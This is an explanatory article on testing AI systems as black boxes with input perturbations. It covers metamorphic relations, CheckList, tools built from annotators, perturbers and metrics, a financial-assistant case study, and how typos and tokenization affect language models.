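# Testing AI systems as black boxes with systematic input perturbations

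## What perturbation testing is and the problem it solves

Perturbation testing assesses an AI system by comparing its outputs on ordinary inputs with its outputs on altered versions of those inputs. The alteration, or perturbation, might be a typing error in a question, a paraphrase, a different name in a loan application or noise added to a photograph. Before running a test, the tester specifies how the two outputs should relate. For example, a typing error in a customer's complaint should not cause the system to classify it as praise. Engineers run sets of these tests, called suites, to find faults and to detect when an update has made a system worse.

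Perturbation testing needs only black-box access, which means the tester can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the system's code, internal states or weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Most people who use a model through a company's paid interface have this kind of access. The system can be a single model or a whole application built around one, and the tester treats it as a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). White-box access lets the tester see the internals as well. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) argues for white-box access in bias audits because a black-box tester can only find biases that some input reveals. For example, a model may look unbiased when the tester swaps openly gendered words but still react to other words that imply a person's gender.

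### The oracle problem

The familiar way to test a model is with an answer key. People write down the right output, the label, for each of N inputs, and the tester reports the share of inputs on which the model agrees with the label:

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ, and the bracket equals 1 if the system's output matches yᵢ and 0 otherwise. The formula can't be computed without labels, and most inputs a system will receive in use don't have them.

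In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides if an output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) defines the oracle problem as the situation where checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible, including when an oracle exists but would take too many resources to use. Its example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester could confirm that no shorter path exists by listing every path between the points, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network.

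The problem is worse for language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that their failures can be rare and can depend on the exact phrasing, so a tester may want millions of inputs, far more than annotators can label. Terragni adds that developers used to collect labelled data to train their own models and could hold some back for testing, but a team that now takes a ready-made model and adds a few examples usually has no labelled data for testing. Even with labelled data, a single label per input would not be enough for many tasks, because several outputs are acceptable. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a review of 93 studies, mention question answering, code writing and dialogue as examples.

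### Metamorphic relations

A tester who cannot say what one output should be can often say how two outputs should compare. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain this with the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell at sight whether that is right. But every number x satisfies

sin(π − x) = sin x

so the tester runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and looks whether the two results agree to within rounding. If the second run returns +0.5365, the program has a fault. The tester learns this without knowing the sine of either number, and without knowing which of the two results is the bad one.

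A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation. The original input, 12, is the source input, and the one made from it, π − 12, is the follow-up input. The rule doesn't have to be an equality. In another example from Segura and colleagues, adding a keyword to a web search should never raise the number of results. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation, although nobody could say whether either count was correct.

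The same method works on language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the standard task of classifying whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Their relation was that two paraphrases must get the same classification. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source input and "entailment" to its paraphrase. At least one answer must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without a label. In this case "neutral" was correct. The hypothesis was that a man was performing, but based on the premise he could have been playing at home.

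Cho and colleagues state the general form as an implication, which for two inputs reads:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Whenever the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation Rₒ. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). For the paraphrase test, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is again f(x₁) = f(x₂). The test reports a fault exactly when Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false. A language model's input has two parts, the text and the instruction that tells the model what to do with it. Cho and colleagues alter only the text so that the outputs stay comparable.

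The definition also covers longer chains of inputs. If a system judges that question a means the same as questions b and c, it should also judge that b and c mean the same thing.

The test is valid only if the relation is a necessary property of the task, one that no correct system could break. This can be proved for the sine function, but for language it is a judgement about meaning, and the test raises a false alarm when a paraphrase changes the sense. Whether the relation holds also depends on the output format. In Zheng and colleagues' example, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not affect the output if the only choices are positive, neutral and negative. On a numerical scale, the same change could properly raise the score.

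A tester can apply a sound relation to any number of inputs, so adding more tests takes little work. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on three models. On average, the outputs broke the relation in 18% of the tests, including false alarms. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%.

### Invariance tests, directional tests and known answers

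*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. CheckList sorts tests into three types. One of the trial tasks was sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

In an invariance test, the output should stay the same after the perturbation. Ribeiro and colleagues took tweets addressed to airlines and replaced one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", which should not change a tweet's sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 20.8% of the tweets. A failure meant that the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

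In a directional test, the output should change in a stated way, or at least not move in the wrong direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. When negative phrases like this were added, the sentiment score from Google's model rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Some directional tests specify the exact new output. For example, if a system judges whether two questions are duplicates, changing the country in only one of them should make the answer no. Cyberey and colleagues observe that perturbations that change the right answer are harder to generate automatically, because the new answer depends on the task.

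A test with a known answer needs no perturbation. The tester writes simple sentences whose label is obvious, usually by filling in a template, and compares the model's output with that label. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a minimum functionality test and liken it to the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code. On negated sentences like "I didn't love the food", Google's model failed 76.4% of the time. All these figures describe the models of late 2019. Templates make it easy to produce labelled sentences, but they cover only the sentences somebody thought to generate. Invariance and directional tests can run on text from real use, even if it is unlabelled.

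### Ordinary variation and attacks

People misspell words and phrase the same question in different ways. From here on, "perturbation" means a change of the sort that ordinary use produces. Testing a good sample of these changes gives an estimate of how often ordinary users will run into a failure, but it can easily miss the rare input that an attacker would find. An attacker searches for any change that makes the system fail, and with white-box access can follow the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. A successful search proves that a damaging input exists but gives little idea of how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

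Such changes cause trouble even without an attacker. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and test only ordinary paraphrases, which had first passed automatic checks for sameness of meaning. They ran 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of the questions received a different grade after paraphrasing.

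### From numerical programs to CheckList

Segura and colleagues trace checks of this kind to earlier work on numerical programs, in which testers checked identities much like the one for the sine. The name came later, from *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). The report started from the slightly different problem of what to do with a test that a program has passed. Testers seldom looked at such tests again, but Chen, Cheung and Yiu assumed that the program still had a fault and used the passed test to build new tests.

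One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly reports 25 in sixth place. Its neighbours, 18 and 40, should then be in fifth and seventh place. The program finds neither, because it skips an element each time it moves to the right-hand half. Their paper already noted that the technique works without an oracle, which later became its main attraction. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that by 2018 one simple relation had exposed over 100 faults in two popular C compilers, which turn source code into machine code.

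The literature search by Cho and colleagues found no paper before 2018 that spelled out metamorphic relations for language systems. CheckList followed in 2020, when models were matching or beating human accuracy on several benchmarks. It organizes tests in a matrix, with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and robustness to typing errors, and a column for each of the three test types. The tester considers what tests could fill each cell. Because the tests use only inputs and outputs, Ribeiro and colleagues could run the same ones on three commercial services and two research models. The research models beat human accuracy on a benchmark of duplicate questions, but swapping the order of the two questions changed their predictions in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases.

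Ribeiro and colleagues then had practitioners try the method. The Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model, which had already been through many rounds of testing and repair, spent about five hours with CheckList. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, had time for about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. A more controlled study gave 18 practitioners two hours each to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list plus templates and a tool that suggests words to fill them in.

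| Average per participant | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities alone. Templates multiplied the number of test cases about fortyfold but added less than one bug per person. The groups were small, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, though a new rater arrived at nearly the same totals. A more serious limit is that participants wrote only tests with known answers, to save time. The study therefore supports going through capabilities one by one, but it did not test the value of invariance and directional tests. CheckList also let teams save their tests and rerun them on other models. Later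 suites extend this idea by building each test from separate parts that sort the inputs, alter them and score the results.

### Agreement between wrong answers

When a relation holds, the two outputs are consistent with each other, but both may still be wrong. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their source inputs came from labelled datasets. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the source answer was wrong. These cases made up nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers. The rate is partly an artefact of one task, identifying how two people or things are related, where the dataset accepts only one label even though several may be right. On the premise-and-hypothesis task, which has three fixed answers, the relation held despite a wrong source answer in 23% of tests.

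Larger models may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question repeatedly and separated errors that kept the same meaning in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the stable ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. They repeated the questions word for word, so the result is only indirect evidence about paraphrase tests.

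One template in CheckList's negation tests produced sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", for which the right answer is positive or neutral. Microsoft's model labelled all of them negative. Suppose a tester makes an invariance test from these sentences by pairing each with another that differs only in the thing described. The model would label both sentences negative, so every pair would pass. The test's failure rate would be zero even though the model gets every sentence wrong.

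## Composing scenarios from annotators, perturbers and metrics

An accuracy score on the same negated sentences would expose the fault that the invariance test misses. Testers can compute it from the existing outputs, without querying the model again. Sorting a mixed set of sentences by whether they contain a negation would then show where the errors occur, again without new queries. Testers can make such changes easily only if they write the sorting, the alteration and the scoring as separate functions, so that they can change one without changing the others.

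### Three functions and their types

Let X be the set of possible inputs to the system under test, f, such as all questions in text form, and Y the set of its possible outputs. The system's input and output format, "text question in, text answer out" for instance, is its signature. The three parts of a test are functions too:

annotator a: takes an input from X, returns a category

perturber p: takes an input from X, returns an altered input from X

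metric m: takes a list of outputs from Y, with their labels if it needs them, and returns a number

All inputs to which an annotator gives the same category form a slice. A scenario is one annotator, one perturber (or none) and one metric. To run it on inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the tester alters each input, sends it to the system, sorts the results into slices and scores each slice:

score for category c = m( { (f(p(xᵢ)), yᵢ) : a(xᵢ) = c } )

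Suppose the system answers questions about shares. The annotator sorts questions into short and long, the perturber swaps two neighbouring letters, and the metric is the proportion of correct answers. The question "Which Swiss banks pay a dividend?" belongs to the short slice. The system receives it as "Which Swiss bnaks pay a dividend?", and its answer counts as correct if it matches the label. The scenario produces two numbers, one for misspelt short questions and one for misspelt long ones. If the tester replaces the metric with average answer length, the result is a second scenario that uses the same outputs.

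The formula applies the annotator to the source input xᵢ, not the altered one. This matters when a perturbation changes the property that the annotator measures. For example, a wordy paraphrase can turn a short question into a long one. If the tester grouped questions by the length of their altered versions, the clean and perturbed scores for "short" would cover different sets of questions.

The formula also reuses the source input's label, which is correct only when the perturbation does not change the correct answer. If a directional test changes the answer, the perturber must return a new label with the new input, or the metric must specify how the output should change. Some metrics require a perturber because they compare f(xᵢ) with f(p(xᵢ)). One example is the proportion of flips, which are items whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

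### Zeno and perturber

In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) describe a testing framework built from parts of this kind. They first interviewed 18 people who develop machine learning systems. Ten of them made special test sets to check suspected failures, but nobody who did this testing used a standard framework, mainly because existing tools didn't fit their data or models.

Zeno users write up to four kinds of Python function. A model function runs the system and returns its outputs, and a metric function returns a summary number for any subset of the data. A "distill" function adds a column of new information about each input, so it acts as an annotator, and a "transform" function is a perturber. All four take a table of data and a description of what each column holds, which is why the framework can handle images and sound recordings as well as text.

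In one case study by Cabrera and colleagues, annotators revealed a model's weakness without any perturber. A researcher was auditing a model that detects lesions in small patches of breast X-rays. The model was about 80% accurate on 6,635 images, but its developers struggled to find where it failed because the dataset held almost no descriptive information. On the advice of medical imaging researchers, the auditor took dozens of measurements from an existing software library and turned each into a distill function. Filtering the images by these measurements showed that the model did significantly worse on denser tissue, which radiologists also find harder to read.

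Distill functions can return a continuous quantity, such as the loudness of a recording, and the user then decides where to cut it into slices. Some distill functions also depend on the system's outputs. Zeno has to run these again for every model, so it inspects the code of each function to find them. It runs every distill function on both the original and the altered inputs, so the user has to decide which of the two values defines the slice.

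A perturber can also be a standalone product. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a free library from IBM Research with 68 text perturbations. A program calls perturb(text, name, params, seed) and gets the altered text back. The seed is a number that fixes any random choices, so the same call returns the same text every time, unless the perturbation uses a language model to do the rewriting. The library does not send anything to the system under test or compute a score.

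Tran argues for this separation because researchers keep writing their own perturbations, so "typos" in one study may be a different edit from "typos" in another. Tran contrasts the library with *Brittlebench* (2026), a research suite that accepts custom perturbations and works with any model but bundles the perturbations with the code that runs and scores the models.

Because a perturber outputs the same type of data it takes as input, a tester can chain perturbers by feeding the output of one into the next. The order can change the result. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while deleting the space first gives "Helloworld". Each ordered chain is therefore a separate perturber, and the number of chains grows quickly. Four perturbers make twelve ordered pairs.

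Tran's catalogue also shows the limits of matching parts by type. One family of its perturbations rewrites JSON Schemas, which are formal descriptions of how data must be structured. Like all the others, these perturbations take text, but they leave an ordinary question unchanged because it contains no schema. A suite that matched parts only by "text in, text out" would include them anyway, and the system would look perfectly robust because its input had not changed.

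### PiCrystal

QuantPi, a German company that grew out of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, built its commercial testing engine, PiCrystal, on the same three parts. The most detailed public description is a case study published by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. QuantPi calls an annotator an "embedder", which can be confusing because in machine learning an embedding is usually a list of numbers that represents a text or an image.

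| Part | Takes | Returns | PiCrystal's name | Zeno's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | an input | a category | embedder | distill function |
| Perturber | an input | an altered input | perturber | transform function |
| Metric | outputs, and labels if needed | a number | metric | metric function |

QuantPi defines an embedder as "a function whose purpose is to extract properties from data". Its perturbers modify the input data or add noise to it so that the engine can test robustness. Embedders and perturbers are both specific to a use case. QuantPi's metrics take the model, a dataset and possibly test-specific settings, and return values that represent performance, robustness or fairness. This definition is broader than a function of outputs and labels, which can be computed from stored results, because a metric that receives the model can also send it new queries.

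The engine generates scenarios by combining annotators, perturbers and metrics that all work on the same types of inputs, outputs and labels. An annotator or perturber for photographs won't work on a system that takes text. A metric that counts wrongly transcribed words works for a speech recognizer but not for a system that returns a credit score, and accuracy can't be computed if the dataset has no labels. These scenarios can run on any other system with the same signature, though a matching signature guarantees only that they will run.

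The public description doesn't say whether PiCrystal uses every compatible combination or selects among them, and the code is closed. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report in the European Union's database of research projects, calls PiCrystal "proprietary technology". It covers February 2024 to January 2025, when QuantPi developed the concept of embedders, perturbers and metrics with EU funding. According to the report, the engine sends few queries, avoids redundant calculations and delivers results more than five times faster than assessing each risk separately. The speed figure is QuantPi's own, and the report doesn't describe how the company measured it. A catalogue entry, OECD's *QuantPi Platform for AI Risk Management*, also credits the engine with high computational efficiency, but the OECD doesn't vet the tools it lists.

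According to a later CORDIS article, *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, the software creates the test suites and reports results by metric, subgroup and scenario, while people define what the system is for, choose which definition of fairness applies and set the passing scores.

### How many scenarios, and how many calls

The following example generates a suite in the simplest way, by combining every annotator with every perturber and every metric. This rule is for illustration and is not QuantPi's own.

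Take a system that answers customers' questions and a dataset of 100 questions with reference answers. The tester has five annotators (length, type of question, subject, difficulty and the customer's region), four perturbers (typing errors, paraphrases, missing punctuation and all capitals) and three metrics (correctness, similarity to the reference answer, and whether the answer stays under 200 words). The clean input counts as a fifth option beside the perturbers. The number of scenarios is

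5 × (4 + 1) × 3 = 75

If each scenario ran on its own, the tester would send 100 questions 75 times, which makes 7,500 calls to the system. But the system only ever sees five versions of each question:

100 × (4 + 1) = 500 calls

The tester makes these 500 calls once and stores each output with its question number and the name of the perturber. The five annotators and three metrics then read from the store. In general, A annotators, P perturbers, M metrics and N inputs give A(P + 1)M scenarios and require N(P + 1) calls. A sixth annotator would add 15 scenarios and a fourth metric would add 25, both without new calls. A fifth perturber would add 15 scenarios and require another 100 calls.

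Zeno stores the outputs of all its functions in this way, so repeat runs are immediate. The saving depends on what the metrics do. If the tester asks every question ten times because the system's answers vary between runs, the total rises to 5,000 calls. If a metric uses a second language model to judge correctness, the tester also pays for 500 calls to the judge. If the third metric were the proportion of flips, it could not be computed from the clean input alone, so it would contribute 20 scenarios instead of 25, for a total of 70 scenarios.

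Because the scenarios reuse outputs, their results are also not independent. Each output enters one scenario for every pairing of an annotator with a metric, so a single strange answer to a misspelt question affects 15 of the 75 scenarios. A dozen failed scenarios could therefore all result from the same few answers.

Slices are small in a suite of this size. If each annotator has four categories of equal size, a slice holds about 25 questions, and one answer moves its accuracy by four percentage points. The whole suite produces 300 slice scores from 100 questions, which are too few questions to distinguish most real differences from chance. Combining two annotators, for example to look at difficult questions from one region, gives 16 groups of about six questions each. QuantPi met this problem when it assessed a system that recommends job candidates on the recruiting site Stepstone. According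 to CORDIS, that case showed that tests of overlapping characteristics, such as age and sex together, need large and representative datasets.

### Scenarios as descriptions of use

Before choosing any of these parts, somebody has to decide what the system is for and what could go wrong. Other bodies use the word "scenario" for a written account of this. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation scenario as part of the conceptual foundation of a test. The scenario contains a narrative, the objective of the evaluation, the industry, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the intended outcomes, the good and bad impacts, and the measures of success.

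The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, asked experts in financial services for uses of AI in their work. The answers included writing credit memos, filing reports of suspicious activity and supporting call centre staff. A language model then expanded these uses into 107 scenarios in three stages, and people reviewed the results of each stage. A computer could not run any of these scenarios as a test without further work, but a tester could use one to decide which customers an annotator should distinguish and which errors a metric should count. A single description could lead to dozens of scenarios in QuantPi's sense.

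### The test of Unique's research assistant

The AI Verify Foundation's case study follows QuantPi through this process on a working product. The foundation and its parent authority launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how companies test applications built on generative AI. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report on the pilot, each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside organization had to test the whole application, not only the language model inside it. Seventeen organizations put forward an application, and 16 specialist firms tested them.

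QuantPi tested the Investment Research Assistant made by Unique, a company that sells AI software to banks and other financial firms and has more than 40 customers. The assistant helps bank staff who advise clients. They describe in ordinary language what a client is looking for, such as shares with a good sustainability rating. The assistant finds matching shares, uses a language model to extract the reasons for each one from fact sheets, and drafts an email to the client. It relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model to use in its answer. Unique uses models from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google rather than training its own.

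#### From a list of risks to a set of tests

The two firms began with a broad list of risks:

- advice that breaks consumer protection rules or a bank's internal policies, such as offering cryptocurrency to a client who may not trade it
- worse advice for some groups of clients
- recommendations without a clear rationale
- disclosure of too much information about a client
- poor financial results for clients
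- biases in the underlying language model, such as a focus on companies that survived and neglect of those that failed
- advisers who use the tool to produce advice that benefits themselves

The pilot tests covered much less. QuantPi tested the assistant for inaccurate answers, hallucination (statements that the model makes up) and answers that depart from the retrieved documents. It tested a second use case, document search, for inaccurate and irrelevant results. Some of the other risks couldn't be tested because the necessary data was missing. An annotator can't sort clients by ethnicity if regulation prevents the bank from recording it, and the firms named this as an obstacle to testing for bias.

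#### Testing the assistant

QuantPi scored the assistant's answers with two metrics. The first, cosine similarity, compares an answer with a reference answer. Software converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and computes

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u and v are the two vectors. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction. QuantPi then counted what proportion of the answers passed a threshold of 0.4 and what proportion passed 0.8. If four answers scored 0.35, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.9, three quarters would pass the lower threshold and half would pass the higher one. The case study doesn't explain the choice of these thresholds, and a high similarity is no guarantee that an answer is correct.

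The second metric, faithfulness, compares an answer with the passages the search supplied. A language model breaks both into claims and checks how many claims in the answer also occur in the passages. A score of 1.0 means that every claim in the answer occurs in the passages. An answer based entirely on the wrong fact sheet would also score 1.0, so faithfulness can't replace the comparison with a reference answer.

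QuantPi computed both metrics using four annotators (question length, type, subject area and level of complexity) and one perturber, which added typing errors. If each similarity threshold counts as a separate metric, all the combinations would give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 scenarios. The case study doesn't report how many QuantPi ran.

#### Testing the document search

For document search, QuantPi treated the search component as a separate black box. It takes a question, as the assistant does, but returns a list of text passages, ten in these tests. The annotators for length and type of question and the perturber for typing errors could therefore serve again, while the different output format called for other metrics:

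- *Lenient retrieval accuracy* is 1 for a question if the relevant passage appears anywhere in the list, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Mean reciprocal rank* also takes account of the position. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and the metric is the average over all questions. Three questions with relevant passages in first, second and fourth place give (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.
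- *Word overlap* measures how many words of the reference text occur in a retrieved passage, regardless of order. QuantPi used the passage with the highest overlap.

After the assessment, QuantPi judged word overlap to be the most suitable of the three metrics. It reasoned that the test data were synthetic and might have quality problems, so a metric that required an exact match of word order could lower the search's score because of faults in the data. This is sensible, but a team that chooses a metric after seeing the results can end up with the one that makes the system look best, so later tests should fix the metric in advance. The case study is also inconsistent about the data, because elsewhere it describes the original samples as real data from Unique with identifying details removed, and only the altered samples as synthetic.

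#### Samples, hours and costs

The tests used about 100 samples from Unique and 100 modified versions made by QuantPi. Unique's technical staff spent 12 hours connecting the systems and preparing data. Subject experts spent four hours on manual review and writing the reference answers. If they covered all 100 original samples, they had less than two and a half minutes for each. QuantPi spent 60 hours setting up its platform, running the tests and analysing the results.

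The direct cost of using the models was $3.60, or just under two cents per sample. Reusing outputs therefore hardly affects the budget, since even 15 times as many calls would have cost $54. Most of the expense was the 76 hours of work. Reusable parts would save more money if they shortened the setup for the next application, but one pilot isn't enough to tell how many of the 60 hours QuantPi would have to spend again.

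#### What the two firms found difficult

The case study shows how such a test proceeds. It reports no scores for the assistant or for the document search, so it does not show how well Unique's product works or whether typing errors harm it.

It says more about the difficulties. Unique and QuantPi had the most trouble finding test data. According to the AI Verify Foundation, no participant in the pilot had the right dataset to hand. High security standards at both firms complicated access rights, and test accounts took more effort than expected. The firms agreed quickly on what to test, but designing the tests in the time available was harder. They struggled to fit manual review into an automated platform and to match automatic metrics to the finer requirements of a financial summary. Limited time and resources, and the wish to protect intellectual property, restricted testing of components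 inside the application.

The two firms also found the results hard to interpret because the sample was too small for statistically significant findings and they had no comparable application to set the scores against. According to the case study, only a comparable use case could show whether a value of 0.4 is good or bad. The firms listed one comparison for later work, in which they would replace the language model inside the assistant with models from other suppliers. The questions and the format of the answers would stay the same, so QuantPi could run its existing scenarios on each version.

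## Choosing perturbations and checking that they keep the meaning

QuantPi tested Unique's assistant with a single perturber, which added typing errors. Dozens of others would have fit the same function signature. To choose among them, a tester has to decide which changes will occur in use, how strong to make them, and how the output should change, if at all. The tester also has to check that each altered input keeps its original meaning, because a perturber that changes the question produces failures that aren't the system's fault.

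### Which changes, how strong, and what should follow

A record of real inputs is the best guide to what users or sensors produce. Without one, a tester can model how the errors arise. Zhao, Liu and colleagues modelled typing errors in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). Their perturber, MulTypo, replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters that different hands would type. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so it is 1.5 times as likely to pick a nine-letter word as a four-letter word. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written in digits or in words, because changing a number can change the answer.

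On average, raters judged MulTypo's typos natural in 10 of 15 English sentences, but in fewer than 5 of 15 when the edits ignored the keyboard layout. Models performed better on MulTypo's typos than on those edits, so testing with random errors will probably overstate how much typos hurt performance. MulTypo's typos are still synthetic and may differ from those a system's own users make.

MulTypo's strength setting is the ratio of typos to words, so 0.1 means one typo for every ten words. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people compare 45 prompts with their altered versions at three settings. The raters judged that both the meaning and the key information survived in 88.3% of prompts at 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. With so few prompts, each figure could be off by roughly ten points, but even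 the lightest setting damaged some prompts.

A prompt that raters consider damaged may still be answerable. At the 0.7 setting, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 96.8% to 91.0%. The raters' percentages are averages over six benchmarks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show why a tester should decide in advance whether a valid perturbation must preserve the whole meaning or only the right answer. Liu and colleagues treat 0.7 as a stress test rather than as everyday typing. To estimate ordinary failures, a tester should match the strength to the error rate in the system's own logs.

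The expected effect on the output depends on both the task and the edit. In question answering, for example, putting text in capitals should leave the answer unchanged, so it calls for an invariance test. But under one relation in the catalogue of Cho and colleagues, putting a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment more strongly positive or negative.

### How an edit reaches a language model

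Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of receiving the letters. Most tokenizers give a common word its own token and split a rare one into pieces, so a typing error can turn one familiar token into several that the model has seldom seen together. Reformatting a number can also change its tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "1337" into "133" and "7", but writing the number as "1,337" produces different pieces.

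*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the tokenizer's influence by training 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data but different tokenizers. The models were tested on simple questions that native speakers of five languages had altered in realistic ways, for instance by typing Turkish on an English keyboard. Two unusual tokenizers made models much more robust than the standard kind did. One splits text into single bytes, and the other looks ahead in the text before each split. All 14 models did poorly on decorative Unicode characters and technical notation.

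The differences between these models must come from their tokenizers, though not only from how the tokenizers handle errors. The tokenizer also affected how much text each model trained on, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 2. The models were also small, with about one billion parameters each.

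Unfamiliar tokens don't always make a model perform worse. Researchers can leave a text unchanged but split it into tokens in places where the tokenizer never would. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions handled such input surprisingly well. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) extended the experiment to 27 languages and found large differences between languages, models and tasks. Testers therefore can't predict the damage from the tokens alone and have to measure it on the system they are testing.

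### The main families of text perturbation

Tran sorts the 68 perturbations in IBM's library into 11 families and gives a token-level reason why each could affect a model. Most changes that ordinary users make belong to five broad groups:

| Family | Examples | What happens to the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Word | typing errors, "dont" for "don't", "their" for "there" | a familiar word breaks into rare pieces, or another valid word takes its place |
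| Character | all capitals, missing accents, a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one | the text looks the same or nearly so, but the character codes and tokens differ |
| Layout | doubled spaces, tabs, line breaks in mid-sentence | extra tokens for spacing interrupt phrases |
| Padding | blank lines or quotation marks around the text | every later token moves to a new position, and the marks can look like a boundary |
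| Paraphrase | synonyms, simpler wording, translation into another language and back | many tokens change, and often their order |

The library's other families include equivalent ways of writing dates and abbreviations, rewritten JSON Schemas, emotional appeals placed before a question, and a control that returns the text unchanged. Tran marks eight perturbations as out of scope because they change the task or hide instructions in the text. A program can still call them, but a test of ordinary variation should leave them out.

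The change in a question's token count is a poor guide to how much an edit harms the model's answer. In an example from Tran, replacing "of" with "off" in a multiple-choice science question turned a right answer into a wrong one, although the question had 20 tokens before and after. Tran does not say which property of an edit causes such flips.

*Brittlebench* measured how much several families of perturbations reduced accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Its word-level family also includes edits to single characters. The figures below give the average loss across the benchmarks, in percentage points, from the most harmful perturbation in each family.

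| Model | Word-level | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding hardly affected the two commercial models but badly degraded the small open one, so a tester can't rank the perturbation families once and reuse the ranking for every system. All three models are a generation or more behind the current ones. The paraphrase figures may be low because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and language models tend to produce standard wording that other models handle easily.

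### Images and tables of numbers

Image perturbers imitate ways a picture can degrade before it reaches the system, such as blur, poor light, sensor noise or compression. A tester can usually set their strength as a number and raise it step by step. NRTK's *Interfaces*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image models, describes software that produces a series of perturbers differing in one parameter. The toolkit runs the model at each setting and plots the scores as a curve. Unlike a test at a single setting, the curve shows whether accuracy declines steadily or drops sharply at a certain level of blur.

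Some image perturbers also have to change the labels. In object detection, the label is a rectangle around each object. If a perturber rotates or resizes the picture and leaves the rectangle where it was, the metric will count correct detections as errors. A rotated rectangle is no longer parallel to the edges of the image, so NRTK draws a new upright one, either around the rotated shape, inside it or halfway between. According to its documentation, the interface for complete test runs doesn't yet account for changes of dimension.

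Testers usually perturb tables by adding a small amount of noise to numerical columns. The noise keeps the meaning if it stays within the measurement error. If a temperature sensor is accurate to half a degree, noise of half a degree is a fair test. Even so, that noise can push a reading of 79.8 degrees past an alarm threshold of 80 and change the right answer, so testers should set aside rows that close to a threshold or recalculate their labels.

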